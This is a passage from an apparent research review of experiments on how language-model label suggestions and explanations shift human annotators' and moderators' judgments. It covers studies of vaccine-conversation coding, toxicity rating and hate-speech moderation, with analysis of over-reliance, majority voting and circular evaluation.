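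The main material was 200 excerpts, averaging 592 characters, from group conversations held in 2022 about community resources and vaccine decisions. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 categories under seven themes. Crowdworkers hired online coded 20 excerpts each, ticking every category that applied. Five people coded each excerpt. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text beginning "Suggested tags", as the same line with "from AI" added, or as highlighted answers already marked on the form. Each person worked in only one condition. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text condition with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, and again with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, which had a 41-category codebook.

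They then counted how many of the model's labels the reviewers also applied. The unassisted column below compares the control group's choices with GPT-4's labels, which that group never saw.

| Reviewers who had to apply the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown | Llama's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
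| all 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Majority votes exaggerate the change in individual behaviour, because a modest rise in each person's willingness to apply a label can give many more labels the three votes needed for a majority. The shares at the three thresholds imply that a single reviewer applied between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them, and between 65% and 78% after seeing them.

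Telling reviewers that the labels came from AI made little difference to how many they accepted or how helpful they found them. This fits Berzak and colleagues' finding that reviewers favoured a parser's output even without knowing its source. Highlighting the labels in advance had a clearer effect, at least on unanimity, as all five reviewers applied the same 38% of the suggested labels in that condition.

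The suggestions saved no time. Reviewers in the New York control group spent 54 seconds on each excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's labels spent 66 to 79. In Boston the time rose from 72 to 84 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the increase. Pre-annotation had halved the time for tagging words because reviewers no longer had to enter a tag for every word. When coding excerpts, they still had to read a paragraph and consider each theme, and ticking a box takes almost no time.

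Assisted reviewers reported understanding the task and the community better, and most of these differences were statistically significant. Their performance on test questions did not change, and people failed 11.6% of these questions across all conditions. For the test questions, Schroeder and colleagues had chosen excerpts on which almost everyone agreed beforehand. The questions could therefore be used to identify reviewers who had stopped reading, but not those who read carefully and let GPT-4 decide the doubtful cases.

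People neither sped up nor failed more test questions, so automation bias, meaning skipped checking, probably does not explain most of the shift. Anchoring remains possible. So does rational updating, because a crowdworker new to a 20-category codebook has reason to treat a suggestion as a hint about what the categories mean. Suggestions may also remind people of categories that apply but that they would overlook when working alone. The Brazilian annotators in Belcavello and colleagues' study also marked more when they started from machine output.

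### Changes in prevalence and measured performance

Researchers often score a model on a category with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2m / (g + h)

Here g is the number of texts the model gives the label, h is the number the human reviewers give it, and m is the number that get it from both. The score is 1 if the two sets of texts are identical and 0 if they have no texts in common. It combines precision (m/g), the share of the model's labels that the reviewers also gave, with recall (m/h), the share of the reviewers' labels that the model also gave.

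One category in the New York codebook, "basing decisions on data", covers speakers who considered research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. A majority of the unassisted reviewers applied it to 4 of the 200 excerpts. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text, a majority applied it to 19. GPT-4's F1 on this category was .36 against the unassisted labels and .81 against the assisted ones. Both scores fit if GPT-4 had given the label to 18 excerpts, including all 4 that the unassisted majority chose and 15 of those that the assisted majority chose, since 8/22 is .36 and 30/37 is .81. (An appendix lists 12 uses by GPT-4, but with 12 the second score could not exceed .77.)

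Judged on the same 18 labels, GPT-4 therefore appears either to overuse the category badly or to handle it well, depending on whether the people who set the standard had seen those labels. When the standard came from reviewers who had seen the model's own suggestions, average F1 over all 20 categories rose from .47 to .79 for GPT-4 and from .44 to .79 for Llama.

GPT-4's gains varied by category. Its score rose from .20 to .76 on "health education and support" but only from .45 to .55 on "unmet community needs", so reviewers did not simply approve whatever they saw. The score stayed at .81 on discussion of a post-pandemic future, where people and the model had largely agreed from the start.

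A model has an advantage when it is evaluated against labels made with its own suggestions. Other models may also gain, as the parsers did in the experiment by Berzak and colleagues. GPT-4's and Llama's labels agree with each other more than either model's agree with those of the unassisted crowd. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as the standard, Llama's average F1 was .62. A standard built with GPT-4's help would therefore probably raise Llama's score too.

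For a health department, the counts matter more than the F1 scores. When reviewers coded without suggestions, weighing the data appeared in 2% of excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for a vaccine decision. With suggestions, it appeared in 9.5%, level with the wish to get back to normal. An official deciding whether to publish more trial results or talk about reopening schools could draw opposite conclusions from the same conversations, depending on which coding they used. Adding reviewers or reporting their agreement would not reveal the problem, because the suggestions also raise agreement.

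### Housing comments and pandemic tweets

The New York experiment compared different groups of people, but in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same annotators worked with and without a language model's labels. They coded English social-media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made matters better or worse. They worked alone in the first round and corrected the model's labels on another set of comments in the second. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the annotators used the categories in different proportions and combinations.

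Using the same annotators in both rounds rules out differences between groups, but it introduces practice as another possible explanation. The assisted round came second, and annotators who have already coded one set of comments may agree more on the next even without suggestions. The comments in the second set could also have differed in content. Francis and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's own labels on the two sets, and found no similar shift. A real change in content should have shifted those labels too. They conclude that pre-annotation made the annotators' readings converge and eroded their subjectivity. Practice could explain some of the convergence, and a third round without suggestions would help separate its effect from that of the suggestions.

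*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a much smaller trial with the opposite order. Two annotators first corrected a language model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the annotators, and between them and the model, was 70% to 80% in the first round and only slightly lower in the second, which took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to showing the labels. A trial with two annotators could not have detected a moderate effect. The annotators also had no written definitions of the emotions, so the model's answers in the first round may have taught them how to use the categories.

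Suggestions can also pass expert knowledge to beginners. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, tested this with 21 social-science students and a German version of BERT, a much smaller language model than GPT-4. The students decided whether each tweet supported government measures against the virus, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally, or was unrelated to them. Four experts had labelled 200 tweets to train the model. Their agreement was only moderate (0.54 on a chance-corrected scale) before they resolved their differences.

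The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven. One group saw no suggestions, one saw suggestions from the expert-trained model, and one saw suggestions from a model that in the second round also learned from each student's own answers. Every student coded 200 tweets, 60 of them from the set the experts had labelled.

| Group | Accuracy on the expert-labelled tweets | Chance-corrected agreement |
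|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 |
| Fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| Model updated for each student | 83% | 0.65 |

The 20-point gain is weaker evidence for suggestions than it appears, because the 60 test tweets were among the 200 on which the model had trained. Its suggestions on them matched the experts' labels 97% of the time in the second group and 94% in the third, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have beaten the average in either group. Each student in the second group saw only about two wrong suggestions on these tweets, too few to show whether students would catch wrong labels. On tweets held out from training, the model was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the unassisted students. The 140 new tweets that each student coded had no expert labels, so it is unknown whether the suggestions helped there.

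The students did reject many suggestions on these harder tweets. They accepted about 73% in the second group and 68% in the third, and the rate hardly changed from one round to the next. In the second group they changed "neutral mention" to "unrelated" 99 times. One such tweet contained the word "measures" but was about the fashion model Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit, not government policy. These corrections show that the students were reading the tweets, but not how many wrong suggestions they accepted. The researchers also removed one student from the third group who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly everything. This was a reasonable way to clean the dataset, but it excluded the experiment's clearest case of automation bias.

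As in New York, the suggestions changed the apparent distribution of opinion. Students working alone labelled 35% of new tweets neutral and 40% unrelated, while students with the fixed model labelled 42% neutral and 33% unrelated. The experts' figures for their own random sample were 45% and 27%, so the assisted students came closer to the experts. But the model was also biased towards "neutral mention", the most common label in its training data, and the students may have left some of that bias uncorrected. Because the experts defined the task, moving closer to their distribution is probably an improvement, but agreement with them on individual tweets would be better evidence.

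### Training new models on assisted labels

Beck, Lee and colleagues also trained new classifiers on each group's labels, leaving out the 60 test tweets. The classifiers trained on suggestion-assisted labels did better on the expert-labelled tweets than the classifier trained on unassisted labels. The researchers take this as a sign that the experts' knowledge had reached the students through the suggestions.

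That may well be right, but the test favoured the assisted groups. The experts' 200 tweets trained the model that made the suggestions. Those suggestions influenced the students' labels, which were then used to train the classifiers. The researchers tested the classifiers on tweets the same experts had labelled. If the first model had learned a quirk of the experts' labels, the students and then the classifiers could have picked it up, and the test would have counted it as accuracy. New expert labels on tweets not used in training would show how much of the gain was real.

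For the third group, the researchers retrained each student's model on that student's answers after every ten tweets in the second round. By the fortieth tweet, each personal model differed from the fixed one on ten or more predictions. Approved errors could therefore feed later suggestions, as with the medieval Latin treebank, but in a shorter loop. Acceptance did not rise on average, though it varied widely between students, and 70 tweets may be too few for errors to build up.

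### Explanations and wrong suggestions

In tasks with an accepted right answer, researchers can separate the effects of right and wrong suggestions. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, as part of a three-step procedure. A large language model labels each text and explains its choice, a second program estimates each label's reliability, and people re-annotate the texts with the least reliable labels. In the experiment, crowdworkers saw the text alone, with the model's label, or with both the label and the explanation.

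In one task, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They were more accurate when shown both the model's label and its explanation than when shown the label alone or given no help. In the other task, identifying a writer's stance, no form of assistance made a significant difference to accuracy. Megagon Labs, which ran the project, reports that more assistance made people more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, showing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation did not change the size of that loss.

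This is over-reliance as defined earlier. Sending people only the model's most doubtful labels saves them from checking labels that are probably right, but an unusually high share of the labels they do check are wrong. Even if the model did well on the whole collection, its accuracy on such a batch could easily fall below the break-even point, and hiding the labels would then make the review more accurate.

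### Majority votes and shared errors

Projects commonly ask several people to label each text and keep the majority's choice, expecting individual mistakes to cancel out. Suppose five reviewers each make an error on 20% of texts, independently of one another, and that there are only two possible labels. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are wrong. If e is the individual error rate, the probability of this is

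10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

With e at 0.2, the majority is wrong in 5.8% of cases.

Suppose all five reviewers now see a machine label that is right 90% of the time, and each reviewer's error rate is 10% when the label is right and 60% when it is wrong. Each reviewer's overall error rate falls to 15% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%). But a majority of the five is wrong on 0.9% of the correctly labelled texts and 68.3% of the wrongly labelled ones. Overall, the majority is wrong on 7.6% of texts, more often than without the label.

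Extra reviewers make the contrast sharper.

| Number of reviewers voting | Majority error without the label | Majority error with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 8.3% |

With more reviewers, the error in the last column approaches 10%, the model's own error rate. Voting amplifies whatever most people do, and in this example most people follow a wrong label. If only 40% did so, a majority vote of five reviewers would be wrong in 3.9% of cases and the label would help. People running a project that relies on votes therefore need to know whether a typical wrong label persuades more than half of the reviewers, which they can't learn from average individual accuracy.

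The calculation assumes that, given the label, one reviewer's mistake doesn't change the chance that the next reviewer will make it too. It also assumes that unassisted reviewers err independently of one another and of the model. Real texts break both assumptions, because an ambiguous remark misleads many people at once. Suppose unassisted reviewers are wrong on 50% of the texts that the model mislabels and on about 17% of the others, which still averages 20%. A majority of five would then be wrong in 8.2% of cases without the label, and showing it would slightly reduce the error.

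Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a general formula for averaged numerical estimates:

mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here k is the number of estimates, V is the variance of the individual errors, and γ is the correlation between the errors of any two people. Adding people shrinks only the last term. Amin and colleagues call the middle term the correlation floor. Showing everyone the same machine score can lower V by pulling their guesses together, but raise γ because the guesses share the machine's error. A single reviewer may gain from the lower V, while a large panel may lose more from the higher γ.

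### Whether the model is more correct than the crowd

A defender of suggestions can still argue that the movement towards the model is an improvement. Crowdworkers paid to read 20 excerpts may miss categories or misread definitions. If so, GPT-4's score of .47 reflects the crowd's mistakes as much as its own. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that treating higher agreement under assistance as a good sign requires confidence that the model's judgments are more correct than people's, which they say is hard to verify in subjective tasks.

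Studies have found that language models can label some texts more accurately than human annotators. Törnberg (2023) reported this result for political tweets in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examined evaluative language, where several labels are often plausible. A language model was consistently more accurate than linguists in training and came close to a senior researcher, but agreement was too low to make either the human or the machine labels reliable enough for training classifiers.

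Label errors found with the help of models are more direct evidence. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models, including GPT-4, relabel samples from four datasets on whether one text is factually consistent with another. The models' combined label differed from the original in 18% to 39% of cases. Two experts then judged the disputed examples without seeing either label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, and correcting these raised the measured performance of language models by up to 15%.

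Those figures imply that the experts sided with the models in between 28% and 62% of disagreements, depending on the dataset. In three of the four, the original label was right more often than not. The procedure also favoured the models, because the experts re-examined only disagreements. Where a model and the original annotator had made the same mistake, it stayed in the data and the model received credit for it. (The experts were two of the paper's authors, though hiding the labels limited what they could do to favour either side.)

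Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, came closer to the comparison needed for the New York data. Three trained researchers and five language models independently coded 2,560 messages from schoolteachers to an AI system, using a 72-category codebook. An education specialist who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons where the specialist preferred one set, they chose the human codes 51.5% of the time and the models' codes 48.5%, a difference well within chance.

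The models had done worse on measures of agreement. The human coders' sets of codes overlapped with one another by 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical, but the models' sets overlapped with the human ones by only 0.30. A project that treated the human codes as a gold standard would have concluded that the models were much worse than the human coders.

The even split hid large differences between models and between categories. The specialist preferred the codes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to human ones in 59% of comparisons, but those of GPT-4o in 40%. When only the model or only the human coder had applied the category for skills in English and language arts, the specialist agreed with that choice 61% of the time for models and 30% for people. For the category covering teaching support tailored to different levels, the figures were 27% and 86%. Suggestions from one model could therefore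 improve the coding of one category and worsen the coding of another. Liu and colleagues caution that a different specialist might have agreed with the human coders more often, and some of the category figures are based on few cases.

In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) explain how human coders can agree and still be wrong. If coders all treat a raised hand as the sign of an engaged pupil, they will agree almost perfectly and miss every pupil who is quietly absorbed. Thomas and colleagues also warn of circular validation when models help create the labels later used to test models.

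To settle the matter for the New York conversations, several judges who know the codebook well would need to work independently, without knowing the source of each label. They would need to see excerpts on which GPT-4 and the unassisted crowd disagree, and a random sample on which they agree, since the two could share mistakes. If the judges mostly endorsed the label "basing decisions on data" on the extra excerpts where GPT-4 applied it, the crowd had been overlooking the category and the suggestions corrected this. If the judges rejected the label on those excerpts, the suggestions spread an error. If the judges split, the category would need a better definition before anyone could say how common it is. The community workers who wrote the codebook also labelled quotes from the conversations, so their judgments would be a good place to start.

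Some questions allow a firmer test because the correct answer can be measured independently of the coders. Amin and colleagues asked people and models to estimate what share of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic, and checked the estimates against direct ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings. The model had an advantage because a single rating, even from a member of the group, is a very noisy guide to the group's average. This supports using a model to estimate an average. If the aim is to record how opinions within the group differ, pulling reviewers towards one answer would lose that information.

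Current projects sometimes cite the strength of models as a reason to have people check machine labels. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes a gold standard for chemistry tutoring made this way. The researchers refined their instructions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, until its labels agreed closely with human ones (0.86 after correction for chance). Because language models can match human annotators, the researchers did not assume that the model was wrong wherever it disagreed with people. Two annotators then reviewed every label and confirmed or replaced it. The early agreement is evidence that the model applied the codebook much as the researchers did. The later confirmations are weaker evidence because the annotators could see the model's label when they made their decision.

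In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts in several languages by attributes of their writers, annotators gave their own labels before seeing a language model's, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model had picked up clues that people overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the writer was vegetarian. This order lets a project benefit when the model is more accurate than its annotators, and it preserves the unassisted labels needed to measure how often that happens.

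## Toxicity and hate-speech experiments with model predictions

Experiments on toxic language resemble content moderation. Participants read a post, often with a model's label or explanation beside it, and judge whether the post is abusive. Because participants disagree about what counts as abuse, researchers must first decide which machine labels are wrong, as in the studies of conversations and opinions.

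### Defining a right answer

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked participants to predict what share of a group of raters had called a comment toxic. This question has a factual answer, and a participant who finds a comment harmless can still know that most people would not.

Another solution is to define the right answer by a written policy, even if the reviewer dislikes its rules. This suits platforms, which must make a single decision about each post. Other researchers use the majority vote or agreed labels of an existing dataset's annotators.

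The majority judgment of whether a text is toxic can depend on who rates it. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the group a text targets with those from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members to content about Asian people, and higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. If a machine label persuades a reviewer that a remark about Asian people is harmless, a panel of Asian raters might therefore count the change as an error, while a panel of outsiders might count it as a correction.

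Ratings can also change when researchers simply collect them again. Carton and colleagues had 54 people rate each of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each already rated by at least ten other people for an earlier dataset. The model they tested matched the old ratings on half of the comments and the new ones on 37.5%, so at least 12 comments changed category.

### A model chosen to be often wrong

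The main experiment used those 96 comments and ran on Amazon's crowdwork platform in 2018. Participants sorted each comment into one of four categories by the share of raters who had found it toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. The model was a recurrent neural network, an older design than today's large language models. It chose the right category for 86% of ordinary comments.

The model was accurate enough that participants could have raised their scores just by copying it. Carton and colleagues wanted to know whether people could correct a model's mistakes, so they picked many comments that the model had misjudged. They also told participants that the model was "not entirely reliable" and paid them five cents for each right answer.

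The 2×2 experiment varied whether participants saw the model's prediction and whether they saw highlights on the words that led to it. Each of the four groups had 80 people, and each person judged 48 comments.

| Shown with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
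| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |

Showing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 10 points, far more than chance would explain. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

Both results can be true because agreement includes agreement on wrong answers. Of a typical participant's 48 comments, the model was right on 18 and wrong on 30. Seeing the prediction raised agreement by about five comments and lowered accuracy by about one. Those figures would fit if participants gained two right answers on the 18 comments and replaced three right answers with the model's wrong ones on the other 30. Other combinations are possible, because some people may have switched from one wrong category to another. Carton and colleagues did find that accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong, so average accuracy barely changed even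 though participants over-relied on the model.

The average effect also depended on which comments the researchers chose. In this reconstruction, the label raises accuracy by about 11 points where it is right and lowers it by 10 where it is wrong. By the accuracy identity, these effects cancel out if the model is right about 47% of the time. If the effects were the same for a model that was right 86% of the time, the label would raise accuracy by about 8 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because ordinary comments are easier to judge and leave people less room to improve. The experiment could also easily have missed a real loss of two points, because Carton and colleagues planned it to detect a change of five.

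Participants could not tell good advice from bad, and Carton and colleagues conclude that they were as likely to reject one as the other. Participants working alone were more accurate than the model, so anyone who knew both accuracy figures would have had little reason to shift their judgments so far towards the model's. The warning about reliability evidently did not prevent this shift.

Participants took an extra 1.7 seconds per comment, which suggests that, as in the New York experiment, they did not skip checking. They presumably spent the time comparing the model's answer with their own. This evidence is weak because the slowdown was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the least accurate participants from every group.

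### Why highlighted words did not help

Adding highlights to the prediction made people faster but no more accurate. The model based each prediction only on the words it highlighted. Of two further groups of 80, one saw the prediction with only the most telling passage highlighted, and the other saw it with highlights on words that a much simpler program associated with toxicity. Neither kind of highlighting made a significant difference.

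Carton and colleagues suggest that participants could easily spot offensive words such as "morons" but found it harder to estimate how many people would mind them. Marking the words in red doesn't help with that estimate.

Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. Among participants who saw no prediction, highlights raised the share of answers that understated a comment's toxicity from 27.6% to 35.3%, and cut the share that overstated it from 17.9% to 13.3%. The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as not toxic, about half of the sample. Participants seem to have paid less attention to unmarked text, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulator missed events that the aid had not flagged. Among participants who also saw a prediction, highlights increased willingness to question a "toxic" prediction and reduced willingness to question a "not toxic" one.

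### Explanations in sentences

A sentence can convey things that a highlight cannot, such as a stereotype that a post implies but doesn't state. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested this in *BIASX* with 454 crowdworkers who acted as moderators. They all judged the same 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten toxic ones that were hard to recognise, and ten harmless ones that looked toxic. The researchers chose the hard posts from those that a toxicity classifier had got wrong.

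The first group of participants saw no explanation, and the second saw only the name of the group a post targeted. The third saw explanations by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and the fourth saw explanations written by the researchers. The full explanations included the target and implied stereotype of a toxic post, or a reason why a post was harmless, such as that it contained swearing but no prejudice.

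On the hard toxic posts, the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points and GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4, although the reported accuracies for the two groups, 64.1% and 56.4%, differ by 7.7 points rather than 4.8. The researchers' explanations were always right, while GPT-3.5's were wrong on four of these ten posts. When GPT-3.5 explained a covertly toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of the people who read the explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. On another post, GPT-3.5 correctly described a stereotype about transgender people, and its explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 points.

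Zhang and colleagues picked these two posts as illustrations, so a typical explanation may have had a smaller effect. Still, the drop on the first post is a clear case of over-reliance. Each explanation also implied a verdict, so the experiment cannot separate the reasoning's contribution to the drop from the implied label's. In the annotation study by Wang, Kim and colleagues, explanations did not change the loss from a wrong label.

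Participants' impressions were a poor guide to the quality of the explanations. About 77% of those who read GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78% of those who read the researchers' explanations. All three kinds of help added four to five seconds to a typical decision, which otherwise took about 11 seconds. The name of the targeted group was only a word or two long, so participants probably spent most of the extra time thinking rather than reading.

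### A bare label compared with a described signal

*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) compared a verdict alone with a description of evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to find details in a text that would improve on a label someone had already given the text. The model produced "signals", each consisting of a phrase such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", an excerpt, and a one-sentence explanation.

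In the experiment, 232 people read 28 conversations between people and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's last reply in each was toxic. The right answer was the majority vote of the people who had annotated the conversations for the DICES dataset. Participants received four kinds of help, each for seven conversations, in an order that varied from person to person.

| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
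|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| "Toxic" or "not toxic" label from a model | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Features of the text, chosen without regard to the existing label | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Signal from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

The described signal raised accuracy by 11 points, although the benefit varied considerably between people. The bare label made no detectable difference. In every condition, including the one without additional help, participants also saw a label from one group of DICES annotators, college-educated millennial Asian women. The experiment therefore had no unassisted baseline and shows only what a machine label adds to a human label.

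The low scores are puzzling because the group's human label matched the right answer on 84.7% of the test conversations. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, someone who always copied that label would have scored more than 20 points above the participants in all four conditions. Without the signal, participants did no better than chance, so they must often have rejected the label, perhaps because their own idea of toxicity differed from that of the DICES annotators.

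The machine label was probably good too. Guo and colleagues found that the model behind it was about as informative as ComplLLM's signals, which could in theory support decisions that were 87.8% accurate. In Carton and colleagues' experiment, accuracy stayed flat because people followed a poor model about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Following a good model would have raised accuracy, so the flat result in the present experiment suggests that people hardly followed it. The machine label also had limited scope to change their minds, because two labels with accuracies of 84.7% and 87.8% must agree on at least 72% of conversations. On those, it only repeated what participants could already see.

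A description may help because reviewers can check it against the text, whereas the word "toxic" doesn't tell them what to look for. But an experiment would need to separate correct signals from incorrect ones to show whether reviewers do check, and the misleading explanation in BiasX is a reason to doubt it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment on a related idea, in which people report illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It compares AI help that recommends an answer and explains it with AI help that presents evidence for and against several options. The hypotheses are that people will be more accurate with the second kind when the AI is wrong, and faster with the first when the AI is right.

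### Professional moderators

Most participants in these experiments were crowdworkers with little training, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 working moderators from Snapchat for *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts in English, a third without an explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with a structured explanation, which tags the parts of the post that matter. In "immigrants are parasites", it would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

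Moderators took 18.1 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations cut this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the general policy rule made no difference. With the structured explanations, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 did not change significantly, and three became slower. All three slower moderators had seen the structured explanations first, when the material was still new to them.

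The explanations came from people who had annotated the posts for an existing dataset, not from a model. Calabrese and colleagues edited some of them to simulate a model's errors. In each condition, 80% of the posts were hateful and had a correct explanation, 10% were hateful and had a wrong one, and 10% broke no rule but had an explanation of a supposed violation.

Accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations. For hateful posts, this is weak evidence that moderators resisted the errors, because a moderator who accepted a wrong explanation of why a post is hateful would still make the right decision. Harmless posts are a better test, because accepting the explanation means removing a post that should stay. Each moderator judged about 80 of these per condition, and the lack of a significant change suggests that professionals resist such errors better than the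 crowdworkers in BiasX did.

The study did not measure the effect of flagging a post. Its example screens introduce each post as one that someone has already reported as potentially harmful, so comparing posts with and without explanations shows only what an explanation adds to that message. The study also did not measure how moderators respond to a real model's mistakes, which may be more frequent and less obvious. According to Calabrese and colleagues, the best available system for producing structured explanations had an F1 score of only about 53%.

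### Queues of flagged posts

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues showed 283 people 12 tweets that a language model had classified as anti-Asian hate. Six were hateful according to the dataset's labels, and six were not. One group saw the tweets with the most influential words highlighted. A second group saw a slightly altered version of each tweet that the model no longer classified as hateful, and a third saw no explanation.

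The third group, which saw no explanation, was not a control for the machine label, because its members also had to say whether they agreed with "the AI prediction" that each tweet was anti-Asian hate. It was a suitable control for the study's purpose, which was to find out how explanations affect accuracy, speed and distress, and whether Asian participants fare worse. For example, highlights reduced distress compared with no explanation.

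Suppose participants in all three groups had called eight of the 12 tweets hateful. The flags might have persuaded them, or the tweets might just look hateful, which is presumably why the model flagged them. Comparing the groups could not show which explanation was right, because any effect of the flags would be the same in all three.

Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. A reviewer who accepted every flag would be right on six of the 12 tweets, and so, on average, would one who guessed. The participants who saw explanations averaged about 47%, slightly below both. (Nguyen and colleagues report that highlights gave significantly higher accuracy than altered tweets, but the printed averages differ by only about one point, too little for the effect size they give.)

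An experiment on the flag itself would need a group that sees the same 12 tweets with no mention of a model. It would also need tweets that the model did not flag, some of them hateful, to test whether a missing flag makes reviewers less alert. In systems already in use, researchers can sometimes compare items just above and just below the score that triggers a flag, as they have done with Wikipedia edits.

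False alarms in a real moderation queue are often hard to recognise. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ranked tweets in several languages by a model's hate score. On average, 38% of the top 0.5% were offensive but not hateful, meaning they contained swearing or aggression but attacked no protected group. Reviewers may misjudge such tweets even without seeing a flag, so when they confirm many false alarms, the flags have not necessarily misled them.

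### Similar agreement on different samples

Developers of a dataset can also test whether machine labels influenced their own annotators. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did so in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* for a collection of images paired with text. In many pairs, the image and the text are harmless separately but hateful together. Ten graduate students annotated the collection, with three students labelling each pair. Before they labelled the combination, they saw hints beside it from two versions of the language model Qwen, with judgments of whether the text alone and the image alone were hateful, and explanations.

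To check for anchoring, the same students labelled 500 new pairs without hints. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. After the researchers filtered the labels, agreement was 0.94 in both cases. Sun and colleagues concluded that the hints had a negligible influence.

The similar figures are some evidence against a strong effect, because a strong pull towards one answer usually raises agreement, as it did when crowdworkers saw GPT-4's themes. But, as with the pathologists who edited a model's drafts, steady agreement does not show that the labels stayed the same. If hints raised the share of pairs that annotators called hateful from 40% to 60%, and annotators disagreed as often as before, chance-corrected agreement with two categories would be exactly the same, although at least a fifth of the labels had changed. The 500 new pairs might also have been easier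 or harder than the others, which could hide an effect or create one. The students had already worked with the hints, so they might have kept using standards they learned from them.

Agreement after filtering is even less informative, because the filter removes disagreement. In building the full collection, Sun and colleagues dropped 2,593 of 8,438 pairs for lack of consensus. They then dropped another 276 because the annotators' majority label differed from the label expected from the pair's source or the prompt that produced it. Some of these were probably faulty examples, but in others the annotators may have been right to overrule the expected label. The finished collection excludes all of these pairs, so it can't show how often that happened.

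A better test would randomly assign annotators to label the same pairs with or without hints, then compare the labels. The most informative pairs would combine a harmless text and a harmless image into something hateful. On these pairs, annotators in the hint group would see two "not hateful" hints, each correct for the text or image alone. If the hints act as anchors, that group should miss more of the hateful combinations.

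### Rules for when to trust the model

People have trouble telling a model's right labels from its wrong ones, so another approach is to have them write rules for when to trust the model instead of judging each label. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had 240 crowdworkers do this for a toxicity model. Participants searched for a word, read comments that contained it, and decided whether the model handled such comments well. For each word they added to their list, the system would report any comment that contained it and that the model predicted to be toxic.

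Some participants worked without the model and wrote simpler rules, which reported every comment containing a given word. Reddit moderators already use rules like these in a tool called AutoModerator. The researchers tested both kinds of rule on Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data, and on Reddit comments, which were not.

On Wikipedia comments, trusting the model only where a rule applied gave higher precision than using the model alone and outperformed the simple word rules. On Reddit, the model's F1 score fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Trusting it only where a rule applied still improved on the model alone but did not beat the simple word rules. Lai and colleagues had run a version of their model on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to turn it off because its low precision caused too many false alarms.

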